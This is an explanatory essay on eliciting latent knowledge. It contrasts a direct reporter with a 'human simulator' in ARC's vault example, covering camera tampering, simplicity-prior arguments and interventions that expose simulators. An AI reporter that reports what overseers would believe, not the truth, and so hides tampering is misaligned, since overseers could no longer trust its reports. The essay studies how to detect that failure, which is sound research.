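# Why shared upstream features make a direct reporter and a human simulator hard to tell apart causally

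## The vault example and the two ways a reporter can answer

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning model to report facts that it uses internally but that the people asking cannot check for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of keeping powerful AI systems safe. Much of their argument is about the difference between two ways a model can answer. It can translate its own picture of the world into words, or it can work out what a person would believe about the situation and give that as the answer. The two answers match wherever the person is right, so telling them apart seems to require changing some quantity inside the model and seeing which answer changes with it. This is difficult because both answers may depend on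 the same internal quantities.

### The vault and its predictor

In ARC's example, a diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and movable machinery, and a camera points at the diamond. Nobody can work out by hand how to run the machinery to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system runs it. The system's main component is a predictor, a model that takes in the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate forecast videos as good or bad, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then searches many action sequences for one whose forecast this second model rates as good.

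This search selects for videos in which the diamond looks safe. A plan that loses the diamond but leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera scores as well as one that keeps the thief out. Reading the action sequence helps little because many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later post from ARC, the robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so the footage contains no trace of the theft. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues choose not to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any given set of sensors, and partly because they would rather not keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

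The predictor, however, has to represent the tampering to get the video right. Suppose the thief puts a printed screen in front of the lens, and hours later the screen tears. A predictor that computed the footage from the pedestal alone would forecast an empty pedestal after the theft, and no tear. To forecast a diamond and then a tear, it has to start computing the footage from what is in front of the lens at the moment of the tampering, instead of from what is on the pedestal. So if the forecast shows a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, Christiano and colleagues argue, the tampering must appear somewhere among the quantities the predictor infers.

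The argument is stronger for the tampering than for what happens afterward. Once a perfect fake covers the lens, the footage no longer depends on where the diamond is, so tracking its location does little to improve a predictor trained only on footage. ARC's informal criteria for a clear case of a model "knowing" a fact allow for this, since they require that the fact have observable effects, that some feature of the model's computation correlate robustly with the fact, and that this correlation improve the model's predictions.

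### Two networks, two reporters

To get this information, developers attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

A simplified setting makes it easiest to see what the reporter might compute. ARC supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows into it. The action sequence is at the top and the video is at the bottom. The variables between them describe what is happening in and around the vault, from the voltage on a wire to the presence of a robber, and together they make up the world state. The predictor fixes the actions and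 the first part of the video at their known values, infers probabilities for everything else, and outputs its forecast for the second part of the video. The person also has a Bayes net, with different and mostly coarser variables. Christiano and colleagues grant that no real network or person reasons this neatly, but they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so a method that fails in this simple case is not good enough.

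A direct reporter starts from the world state. It fills in each variable in the person's network by applying a function to some of the predictor's variables. For example, the person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country", while the predictor has one variable for every point in space. The function searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the person's values covers its location. Once the person's variables are filled in, the reporter reads the answer off them.

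A human simulator takes only three things from the predictor: the first part of the video, the action sequence and the forecast of the second part. It feeds these into a copy of the person's network and infers what the person would infer from them. Its answer is an observer prediction, which is an estimate of what a person would believe. If a good fake hides a theft, the direct reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

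Christiano had already written the two down as formulas in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. The person's model of the world consists of a set $S$ of possible histories, a probability distribution $P$ over them, and a function $O$ that gives the observations each history would produce. The machine has its own versions, $S'$, $P'$ and $O'$. For a question $q$ and observations $\omega$, the simulator's answer is

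$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

and the direct answer is

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega))\big)$$

Here "Answer" reads a reply off a distribution over the person's histories, and $c$ translates the machine's histories into the person's. The simulator also contains a translation, but an indirect one. It renders a machine history $s'$ as video and infers which of the person's histories would explain that video, so $c^*(s') = P(s \mid O(s)=O'(s'))$. Suppose there is a cat in the room in one history, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The direct translation $c$ sends the real case to "real" and the fake case to "fake". The indirect one sends both to "real", because both produce the same video and a real cat is the likelier explanation.

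The same distinction applies without cameras. ARC also writes out both reporters as code for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The imagined people of that world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain the counts by objects, one of which (type D) moves diagonally. To give the probability that a D is at a certain place and time, the direct reporter adds up the probabilities of all cell histories in which D's exact pattern of cells appears there at that time. The human simulator converts each cell history into block counts, computes which objects a person would infer from those counts, and adds up the probabilities the person would assign.

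Names for the two reporters vary. ARC calls the direct reporter the "direct translator", a term *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses. Christiano's posts call the direct reporter the intended policy or model, and the human simulator the instrumental one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prefer "evaluation simulator" to "human simulator" in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), because the labels need not come from a person.

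### Why the training data does not choose between them

The natural way to train a reporter is to ask it questions that people can already answer. ARC imagines a weak AI running the vault, with plans so simple that a person who watches the video and reads the actions knows what happened. Sometimes the weak AI tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that the person notices. The person labels each case, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels.

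Let $t$ be the true answer in some case, $b$ what the person believes, and $y$ the label. The label records the person's belief, so $y=b$ always. The developers chose cases that the person gets right, so $t=b$ as well. A direct reporter whose predictor has inferred the situation correctly outputs $t$, and a human simulator outputs $b$, so they give the same answer on every case in the dataset. Any score that compares answers with labels is therefore the same for both, however many cases of this kind the developers add. Friedl and colleagues give an example without sensors, in which a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. A model that has learned correctness agrees with a model that has learned the engineer's verdicts until someone submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

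If the labeller makes mistakes, the two reporters no longer tie, and training can favour the wrong one, the human simulator. Suppose that a reflection in the glass fools the labeller in 20 of 10,000 cases. The direct reporter gives the true answer in those 20 cases, and training counts each one as an error. A simulator that has learned how reflections fool people matches all 10,000 labels. Christiano notes in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that the labeller's errors have to be predictable for this to happen; a simulator can't learn to predict an accidental keystroke.

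ARC estimates that if 10,000 examples were enough to train a direct reporter, a labelling error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable, but a dataset of a billion examples with no errors would require a rate of about one in a billion. To reduce errors, Christiano and colleagues suggest that training could penalise an answer only where a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better. An AI critic could also point out ways the labeller might be wrong, so that the labeller abstains in doubtful cases. They still treat labelling errors as the lesser problem, because even with perfect labels the two reporters fit the data equally well and training could produce either.

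### Causal vocabulary

Because the outputs don't distinguish the two reporters, the remaining evidence is in how each one produces its answer. Describing that takes a few terms from causal modelling. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the computation inside a neural network as a causal graph. Each quantity the network computes is a variable, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the second depends on the first. A variable is upstream of every variable its arrows eventually lead to, and those variables are downstream of it.

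In the simplest version of the vault example, the plan determines the world state, the world state determines the predicted video, and the predicted video determines the observer prediction. The human simulator bases its answer on the observer prediction, while the direct reporter bases its answer on the world state, which is earlier in the chain.

The world state is therefore a common cause of both answers. The philosopher Papineau counts two quantities as causally linked if one causes the other or if they have a common cause, but not if they merely share an effect. The two answers are linked by their common cause, so they rise and fall together although neither produces the other. A shared upstream feature is an internal variable on which both answers depend. The predicted video is a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect, because it carries the influence of the world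 state to the observer prediction.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. It need not involve human action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Setting a variable is different from observing it. An empty pedestal on video is good evidence that the diamond has gone, but editing the video to show an empty pedestal does not move the diamond. To intervene on a network, a researcher runs it once as normal and once with an internal variable set to another value, perhaps one copied from a run on a different input, and compares the outputs.

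Neural networks are unusually well suited to causal experiments. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that, unlike with most things scientists study causally, researchers know the whole causal model down to the individual parameter, can read every variable at once, and can quickly make long chains of interventions. It is much less clear which groups of numbers inside the network correspond to something like "the diamond is on the pedestal", and researchers need to find those groups before they can set them in an experiment on the vault.

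An intervention also has to specify whether variables downstream of the change are recomputed or frozen. Take a run with an honest camera and a diamond on its pedestal, and set the diamond's variable to "absent". If the network recomputes the later variables, the predicted video shows an empty pedestal. If the video is frozen at its old value, the network combines an absent diamond with footage of a diamond. A successful theft would produce nearly the same combination, except that here no variable in the network records any tampering.

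The same choice separates two standard measures of causal effect, which *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) sets out for neural networks. Write $a$ for the old value of the cause and $a^*$ for the new one, $M$ for the mediators and $Y$ for the outcome. The total effect recomputes the mediators:

$$TE = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(a^*, M(a^*)) - Y(a, M(a))\big]$$

The direct effect leaves them frozen at the values they had under $a$:

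$$DE = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(a^*, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a))\big]$$

Removing the diamond and recomputing everything does not distinguish the reporters. The direct reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and so does the human simulator, because a person watching the new video would see an empty pedestal. A trained network also doesn't have to follow the chain above, in which the observer prediction depends on the world state only through the video. *A problem and three ideas*, an early post on the problem, supposes that the model of the real answer and the model of the human answer "share almost all of their computation". If both answers depend on the same internal variables, it is unclear what an experimenter could change to affect one answer without affecting the other.

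## Why both reporters draw on the same internal features

Predicting what people will believe about an event usually requires first working out what happens. Christiano based a 2021 argument on this. In his example, a model watches a few days of video and then answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight, and people supply the training answers. A model that reports its own forecast has to work out what Alice will do, and so does a model that predicts people's answers, because those answers depend mostly on what she does.

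Christiano described a single network with two heads, which are final stages that turn internal results into outputs. One head is a direct reporter and the other is a human simulator. Both use the same world model, where almost all of the computation happens, and they differ only in how they extract an answer from it. Suppose that someone is going to blackmail Alice tomorrow and that nobody else will find out. The shared world model represents the blackmail whichever head is used, but only the direct reporter includes it in its output.

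Evan Hubinger put this into a few lines of pseudocode in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a 2021 follow-up to his work with Christiano. The world model turns the input into axioms, which are basic statements about the situation, and a deduction step derives further statements from them. A last function takes the question and the deduced statements and returns an answer. The two models match line for line until that last function. The honest version translates the question into the model's internal language, finds the answer among the deductions and translates it back. The mimicking version searches the deductions for a statement about how the human answers the question, and outputs the answer quoted there. It can treat the question as a string of characters, without interpreting it.

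### What each head costs

Christiano compared the two heads by the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to specify each one. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a model's probability before any data comes in, so if two models fit the data equally well, the one with the shorter description is more probable. For illustration, Christiano supposed that the world model takes $N$ bits, with $N$ equal to a trillion, the honest head takes 10,000 bits and the head that predicts people takes 1,000. The totals are then $N + 10{,}000$ and $N + 1{,}000$ bits. The 9,000-bit difference is only about nine billionths of the whole description, but it makes the simulator $2^{9000}$ times more probable under the prior.

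The simulator's head can be simple because the world model has to predict people, and so already represents how they use words. The head only has to point to the part of the world model that represents what people put in the training set. The honest head has to specify how the model's internal variables correspond to words, and natural language is full of detail that nobody knows how to compress. The honest model in effect encodes language twice, once in its model of people and once in the head.

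Hubinger thinks it is quite plausible that the honest head could reuse the language already stored in the model of people, but gives two cases where this fails. If the world model represents people as networks of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract a dictionary from those networks. If it represents them at a higher level, with an explicit procedure for putting facts into words, that procedure will include people's biases and mistakes, because it has to predict what they actually say. An honest head that copied this procedure would copy the mistakes too, and so behave like the simulator.

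Christiano proposed offsetting the added complexity of the honest head by using it to help determine the rest of the model. Training would set the model's parameters in two stages. The first stage would specify both heads and part of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. The second stage would fill in the rest, keeping only completions in which the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly.

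If the first stage covers half of the world model, it costs $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits. Without the agreement condition, the second stage would cost another $N/2$, and the total of $N + 11{,}000$ would be worse than either head alone. The condition reduces the cost because it rules out nearly every completion. Once the honest head is fixed, the heads can agree on a rich set of questions only if the people in the world model use words the way the honest head does. A cost of 10,000 bits for the honest head means that a rule for using language, drawn at random from the simplicity prior, is correct with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$. Christiano assumed that people filled in at random would do equally badly, so that the condition saves 10,000 bits:

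$$\left(\frac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\frac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000$$

This is exactly the number of bits needed to specify the simulator on its own. One reader suggested that the saving should be only 9,000 bits, the difference between the heads. Christiano replied that the simulator's 1,000 bits measure how hard it is to specify a lookup of what people say, and that this difficulty doesn't affect how often randomly chosen people would use language correctly.

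The assumption about random people can fail. Christiano's example is a world model that runs physics forward from the big bang until some species with a language takes over. Creatures that arise that way may use language sensibly far more often than a random rule would, in which case the condition saves less. The saving is also limited because training could always make the heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other. The scheme therefore produces a tie at best, so Christiano added a second, more careful labelling process to favour the honest head.

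Hubinger found that even the tie may not hold. The second stage enforces any condition the model can state, using no more bits than it takes to state the condition, and a simulator can also take advantage of this. It could leave its whole world model to the second stage and require that one part of each training input be predictable from the rest. That requirement may determine most of the world model, which would save the simulator a large share of the $N$ bits without its having to specify an honest head. An honest model could impose the same requirement, but the requirement might already determine how people use language, and then the agreement condition would save no further bits. Hubinger also tried checking agreement on all possible inputs that a person should understand, instead of only on the training data, but a world model containing people who understand nothing passes that check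 automatically.

Even if the scheme worked, it would not reduce the sharing, because both heads would still run on one world model, and the people in that model would have been selected in the second stage to fit the honest head. The bit counts concern which reporter training finds, but either reporter's answer comes from the same upstream features.

### From the strawberry to the button

The two reporters also share features because of how their labels are produced outside the network. Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), described an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person sets objects in front of its webcam, and a second person presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The button press comes at the end of a causal chain in which a farm grows a strawberry, the first person carries it to the pedestal, and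 the second person sees it and classifies it as a strawberry. The developers want the AI to learn what a strawberry is, but the labels record when the button was pressed.

A concept further down the causal chain includes whatever comes before it. If the shape of an object causes the second person to press the button, an AI has to take shape into account to predict button presses. But a concept of strawberries leaves out everything that happens after the strawberry reaches the pedestal. Yudkowsky imagines that the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A concept of strawberries can't explain that positive label, so to fit the data as well as possible, an AI has to learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control-room floor. A few convincing plastic strawberries in the training data would likewise favour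 a concept that models the person's mistakes, as misleading reflections did in the vault example.

Yudkowsky concludes that for a sufficiently capable AI, the best-fitting concept will always be whatever causes someone or something to press the button. This conclusion requires the later links in the chain to fail occasionally, because with perfect labels the two concepts fit equally well. But even with perfect labels, predicting the second person's judgement still requires information about the object on the pedestal.

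An AI can also learn the downstream concept late. A weak AI might understand strawberries but not the psychology of the person at the button, and so learn roughly the intended concept. A stronger AI that comes to understand the person can then find that the downstream concept fits better. According to Yudkowsky, letting the AI experiment doesn't help. If it puts a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, the person presses the button, and the result supports the downstream concept.

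One remedy would be to forbid the learned concept from passing through the AI's model of the second person. Yudkowsky worries that the AI might then describe the object in such detail that the description implicitly models how the second person reacts to it. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, since a learning algorithm might cap the complexity of the strawberry concept once it is good enough, or collect every inference about the second person in one place. But the worry also applies to any causal test. A researcher who finds an internal variable that tracks strawberries can't assume that it represents only strawberries. If the variable already contains part of the observer prediction, setting it changes that prediction along with the strawberry representation.

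### One distribution over cell histories

Christiano and colleagues spell out the shared part in their Game of Life example, where people see only block counts. A cell history records which cells are alive at every step. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor starts with a probability for each possible history. It computes the block counts each history would produce, discards the histories that conflict with the observed counts, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

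The result is a distribution $p(\tau)$ over cell histories $\tau$. The predictor uses it to forecast future counts, and both reporters take it as their input. For a question about whether some object is at a given place and time, they compute

$$\text{Direct} = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\, m(\tau) \qquad\qquad \text{Simulator} = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\, h(O(\tau))$$

Here $m(\tau)$ is 1 if the object's pattern of cells appears at that place and time in history $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. $O(\tau)$ is the sequence of block counts that the history produces, and $h$ is the probability that a person who saw those counts would assign to the object being there. To compute $h$, the simulator runs the person's inference. People in this world have rules of thumb about objects, such as that a turbulent region they call "Active" sends out a D on 2% of steps. The simulator discards every story about objects that doesn't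 match the counts, then adds up the probabilities of the remaining stories that put the object there.

So both answers are weighted averages over the same histories with the same weights, and they differ only in the number each reporter assigns to each history. Neither reporter's code infers anything about the cells, because the predictor has already made that inference.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier version of the example, has a case where those numbers differ. Its observers sort what they see into still life, which doesn't change, and soup, which is turbulent. They rely on walls of still life to keep things out. But some kinds of soup might regulate their own cell counts and so look like still life from a distance. Suppose the predictor gives probability 0.6 to histories with an intact wall, 0.2 to histories where self-regulating soup has replaced the wall,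 and 0.2 to histories where ordinary soup has visibly destroyed it. A person who saw steady counts would be 95% sure the wall was intact, and a person who saw the damage would be sure it wasn't. The direct reporter gives the wall a probability of 0.6. The simulator gives it $(0.6 + 0.2) \times 0.95 = 0.76$.

If new evidence lowers the predictor's weight on visible damage to 0, the other two weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The direct reporter's answer rises to 0.75 and the simulator's to 0.95. Both answers rise because the distribution they read has changed, with no change to either reporter.

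The example simplifies the real problem in an important way by leaving the human observers and their camera off the board. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* acknowledges this omission and says that including them would probably make the problem harder.

### Where the simulator gets its model of people

In the Game of Life example, the simulator includes its own model of people because the predictor has none. The simulator in the basic version of ARC's vault example also includes its own model of people. It reads only video and actions, so the diamond's location can affect its answer only through the predicted video. This makes it an evidence-only simulator.

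But a predictor of real footage already needs a model of people. Even one that reasoned about atoms would have to know that the arrangements of atoms that make up people are common in rooms. Christiano and colleagues note that this knowledge would include everything the predictor knows about human psychology. A simulator could use that model instead of building another, as in Christiano's 1,000-bit head. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter are trained together.

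A world-consulting simulator predicts what an observer believes by reading the world state directly. This could happen because people have sources of information besides the camera. Christiano and colleagues mention a person who visits the vault and writes a report. To predict what this visitor believes, a model has to start from what is on the pedestal, whatever the footage shows. A network could also read the world state as a shortcut. People are right about most ordinary things, so it could estimate their beliefs by starting from the facts and correcting for cases where something fools them.

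The shortcut can give exactly the same answers as a simulator that relies on the video. Let $w$ be 1 if the diamond is on the pedestal and $d$ be 1 if a convincing fake covers the lens. The predicted video shows a diamond if either is true, so $v = \max(w, d)$. An evidence-only simulator sets the observer prediction to $b = v$, while a world-consulting one computes $b = \max(w, d)$ without using the video. The two agree on every input, but inside the network, the diamond's effect on the observer prediction passes through the video only in the evidence-only simulator.

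| Human simulator | Where its model of people is | How the diamond's location reaches its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own model of people | In the reporter | Through the predicted video |
| Reuses the predictor's model of people | In the predictor | Through whatever that model reads |
| World-consulting | In either | Directly, and possibly through the video as well |

These descriptions can overlap. The predictor's model of people might use only the predicted footage, or it might also use the world state, since both are available to it. Hubinger's pseudocode allows the second case, because its deduction step can derive a statement about what a person says from any of the axioms.

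The direct reporter may also need a model of people. In a comment under Hubinger's post, a reader objected that an open question has many honest answers, and that choosing among them takes some idea of what the person asking cares about. For such questions, the direct reporter would need something close to a prediction of the person. Christiano replied that the basic task is finding out what the model believes on closed questions, and that a separate process, such as a debate between AI systems, could use those answers to decide what is worth saying. "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is a closed question, so the objection hardly applies to the vault example. But when a reporter answers open questions in conversation, finding a model of people upstream of an answer doesn't show that the reporter is a simulator.

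### Why ARC does not treat reuse as the central case

Reuse was the main example when Christiano first wrote about the problem, and Christiano and colleagues interpret Yudkowsky's discussion as also using it as the main example. They move it to an appendix in their own report, mainly because blocking reuse would not rule out a simulator that builds its own model of people.

One way to stop a reporter from reusing the AI's model of people would be to hide information about people from the AI. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano grants that this would work completely if the AI knew nothing about people, since it would have no such model. In practice, anything people have made in the AI's environment carries some information about how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. Even without that information, a reporter could learn how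 people see the world from the training answers. Christiano was also wary of any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from a system that keeps getting more capable.

The remaining simulator could still have a shorter description than the direct reporter, or run faster. In the Game of Life, the direct reporter has to store the full pattern of cells for each object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs the people's rules about how objects behave, which Christiano and colleagues expect to grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the direct reporter has the longer description. It may also take longer to run, because it has to match every cell in a pattern, while the people's observations presumably get coarser as the objects get bigger. A simplicity penalty would then favour the simulator even without reuse.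 Preventing that would take a method that relies on more than simplicity. Since the two simulators behave alike in most other respects, Christiano and colleagues would rather avoid techniques that work only against reuse. They also say the version without reuse is easier to explain, needs fewer assumptions and applies in domains where the predictor has no people to model. They call the change of focus a small step forward.

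They also ask whether the problem is easier if the predictor contains people. One of their proposals favours a reporter whose description helps to shorten the description of the predictor. This proposal fails if the predictor is very simple, which it can't be if it contains people. But they doubt that this helps, because a human simulator shortens the description of the people just as well as a direct reporter does, so the comparison still depends on the rest of the predictor.

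The argument so far concerns which reporter training would produce, but a causal test starts with a reporter that already exists, and the two simulators may behave very differently in such a test. If the reporter has its own model of people, a researcher can edit that model without changing the predictor's forecast. If the model of people belongs to the predictor, the same edit can change the forecast, for example by making a guard on camera believe that the diamond is gone and raise the alarm. And if the observer prediction reads the world state directly, changing the diamond can still change the simulator's answer even when the researcher holds the predicted video fixed. ARC's appendix gives no reason to expect that a test which exposes an evidence-only simulator would also expose a world-consulting one. Finding out which of them a trained language model contains would take experiments.

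## Which interventions separate them in a small causal model

Three yes-or-no variables are enough to show how a test can expose an evidence-only simulator and miss a world-consulting one. The model below is this text's own illustration and does not come from the literature. Let $S$ be 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it is gone. Let $T$ be 1 if a fake picture of the diamond covers the camera and 0 if nothing does. The predicted picture $O$ shows a diamond if either is 1:

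$$O = \max(S, T)$$

Each reporter answers 1 for "safe" and 0 for "gone". The direct reporter answers $D = S$, and the evidence-only simulator answers $E = O$. The other two reporters are world-consulting simulators:

$$B = 0.3\,O + 0.7\,S \qquad\qquad G = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } T = 0\\ O & \text{if } T = 1\end{cases}$$

The value of the blended simulator, $B$, is its probability of answering "safe". It would match a person who relies on the picture 30% of the time and otherwise hears the truth from someone who has been inside the vault. The gated simulator, $G$, uses a shortcut: it assumes that people are right unless something is fooling them. It bases its answer on the diamond while the camera is uncovered and on the picture once a fake covers the camera.

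Without an intervention, $S$ and $T$ determine everything else, so the network has only four possible states. In three of them, the picture correctly shows whether the diamond is there, and all four reporters give the right answer. They differ only when the diamond is gone and a fake covers the camera: $D$ is 0, $E$ and $G$ are 1, and $B$ is 0.3. If developers train only on cases where the picture doesn't mislead anyone, they leave this state out, and all four reporters fit the data perfectly.

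$E$ and $G$ agree even in the fourth state, so they give the same answer on every input, although they compute it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar pair of linear systems. In one, $X$ affects $Y$, and both affect $Z$. In the other, $Y$ has no effect on $Z$, and a different coefficient on $X$ compensates for the missing effect. Both systems imply the same correlations, but setting $Y$ changes $Z$ only in the first.

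### Five changes to one run

In the starting run, the diamond is in place and nothing covers the camera, so every reporter answers 1. The table shows their answers after each of five changes.

| Change | $S, T, O$ afterwards | $D$ | $E$ | $B$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the diamond, recompute the picture | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the diamond, freeze the picture | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
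| Blank the picture, keep the diamond | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Cover the camera, keep the diamond | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the diamond and cover the camera, recompute the picture | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Removing the diamond and recomputing the picture changes every answer to 0, so even a strong effect of $S$, the shared upstream feature, is no evidence that the reporter is direct. Covering the camera alone doesn't distinguish a direct reporter from a human simulator either, because the fake picture shows a diamond that is really there.

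Freezing the picture exposes the evidence-only simulator $E$, which still answers "safe" after the diamond has gone. The gated simulator $G$ passes this test because nothing covers the camera, so it still reads $S$ and answers "gone", as the direct reporter does. Blanking the picture fails to expose $G$ for the same reason. A researcher who relied on freezing the picture would therefore reject $E$ and trust $G$, even though the two give the same answer to every input and would mislead people about the same thefts.

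Of the five changes, only removing the diamond and covering the camera together separates the direct reporter from all three simulators. This result depends little on the particular formulas, because a simulator predicts what a person would believe in situations that can arise, and in this model the person can be wrong in only one of them, a theft hidden by a fake. An accurate simulator must differ from the direct reporter there as often as the fake fools the person. If a researcher forces the network into a state that can't arise, such as an uncovered camera showing a diamond that isn't there, the simulator could give any answer and still be accurate in every real situation.

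For example, the simulator described earlier that computes $\max(S,T)$ itself and ignores the picture would match the gated simulator in every row of the table. A researcher could tell them apart by covering the camera and blanking the picture while leaving the diamond in place. The gated simulator would then answer 0, and the other simulator would answer 1, like the direct reporter.

More experiments on the diamond and the picture would not expose the gated simulator, because $D$ and $G$ are equal for every setting of $S$ and $O$ while $T$ stays at 0. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* describes a similar case, in which no experiment on three variables distinguishes two probabilistic models, but an experiment that also sets two more variables does. Geneticists face a similar problem when a backup gene takes over from an inactive one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia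 of Philosophy, they can first fix the backup as inactive and then vary the main gene. Covering the camera before removing the diamond similarly fixes the condition under which the gated simulator stops reading $S$.

For the blended simulator $B$, the result depends on how the answer is read. If the reporter outputs only its likelier answer, $B$ matches $D$ in all five rows. This rounding would do no harm in this model, since the rounded answer always matches the diamond. But a reporter that samples its answer from its probabilities would still call a hidden theft "safe" 30% of the time. A researcher who sampled ten answers after the joint change would see "gone" every time with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. Reading the probability directly removes the need to sample.

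A test also has to check that the answer is right after the diamond's state changes, as well as that the answer changed. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters for being sensitive to the predictor's internal state, since a direct reporter can tell whether the diamond has been stolen even when the picture is the same. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary with $S$ without tracking it.

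### Direct and indirect effects

Removing the diamond while holding the picture fixed measures the diamond's direct effect on the answer, as defined earlier. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a discrimination case, which depends on whether an applicant's sex influenced a hiring decision directly and not only through qualifications.

There is no corresponding way to isolate the indirect effect, which passes through the mediator, by holding something fixed, because no variable lies on the direct arrow from the cause to the outcome. Pearl instead leaves the cause at its old value and gives the mediator the value it would have had under the new one. With $a$ for the old value and $a^*$ for the new one, as before, the indirect effect is

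$$IE = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(a, M(a^*)) - Y(a, M(a))\big]$$

In the vault model, this means keeping the diamond but blanking the picture, so that the network gets the empty picture it would have predicted without the diamond. Pearl points out that medical experiments can rarely measure such quantities for an individual, since doctors would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But a researcher can run a network twice on the same input and store the picture from each run.

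The next table shows how much each answer falls when the diamond disappears, first with the camera uncovered and then with a fake image over it.

| Effect of removing the diamond | $D$ | $E$ | $B$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered: total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncovered: direct | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Uncovered: indirect | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Covered: total | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Covered: direct | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
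| Covered: indirect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the camera uncovered, the direct reporter and the gated simulator have identical effects. Covering the camera closes the indirect route, because the picture shows a diamond whether or not one is there. The total effect then equals the direct effect, so the researcher can let the network recompute the picture instead of holding it at an old value. Covering the camera also reduces the gated simulator's direct effect from 1 to 0.

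Pearl gives a medical example of an effect that similarly depends on the setting. A patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. With aspirin held at zero, the level the patient takes without the drug, the drug has no direct effect. With aspirin held at a higher level, it does. Pearl uses "natural direct effect" for the effect at the level the patient would take without the drug, and "controlled direct effect" for the effect at a level the experimenter chooses. For the gated simulator, the controlled direct effect of the diamond is 1 with $T$ held at 0 and 0 with $T$ held at 1. Measuring it only with the camera uncovered gives no information about the covered case.

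The word "direct" can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts $X$ as a direct cause of $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ changes $Y$ while separate interventions hold every other variable fixed at some value. By that definition, the diamond is a direct cause of the answers of $D$, $B$ and $G$. The condition for a direct reporter is stronger, because its answer must match the diamond whatever the picture shows and whether or not a fake covers the camera.

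Direct and indirect effects reliably add up to the total effect only in linear models, so it is also risky to read them as shares of a whole. For the blended simulator they are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to the total and match the weights in its formula. They don't add up for a simulator of a cautious person who believes the diamond is safe only if the picture and a visitor's report both indicate it, with answer $S \times O$. With the camera uncovered, removing the diamond while freezing the picture lowers this answer by 1, and so does blanking the picture while keeping the diamond. Removing the diamond and recomputing everything also lowers it by only 1.

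Freezing the observer prediction instead of the picture would expose every simulator in the model, because a simulator's answer depends only on that prediction. But the researcher would need to know which internal variable is the observer prediction. In $B$ and $G$, that variable is the quantity the reporter outputs, and a researcher who could recognise it as a prediction of someone's belief would already know what kind of reporter it was.

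### Changing one thing and not its rival

Each of the five changes assumes that the researcher can set one variable without disturbing another. Woodward and Hitchcock, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give four conditions that an intervention on $X$ must meet to test the effect of $X$ on $Y$. It must by itself determine the value of $X$. It must not affect $Y$ by a route that avoids $X$. It must not share a cause with $Y$ that works by such a route. And it must leave the other causes of $Y$ unchanged, except those on the path through $X$.

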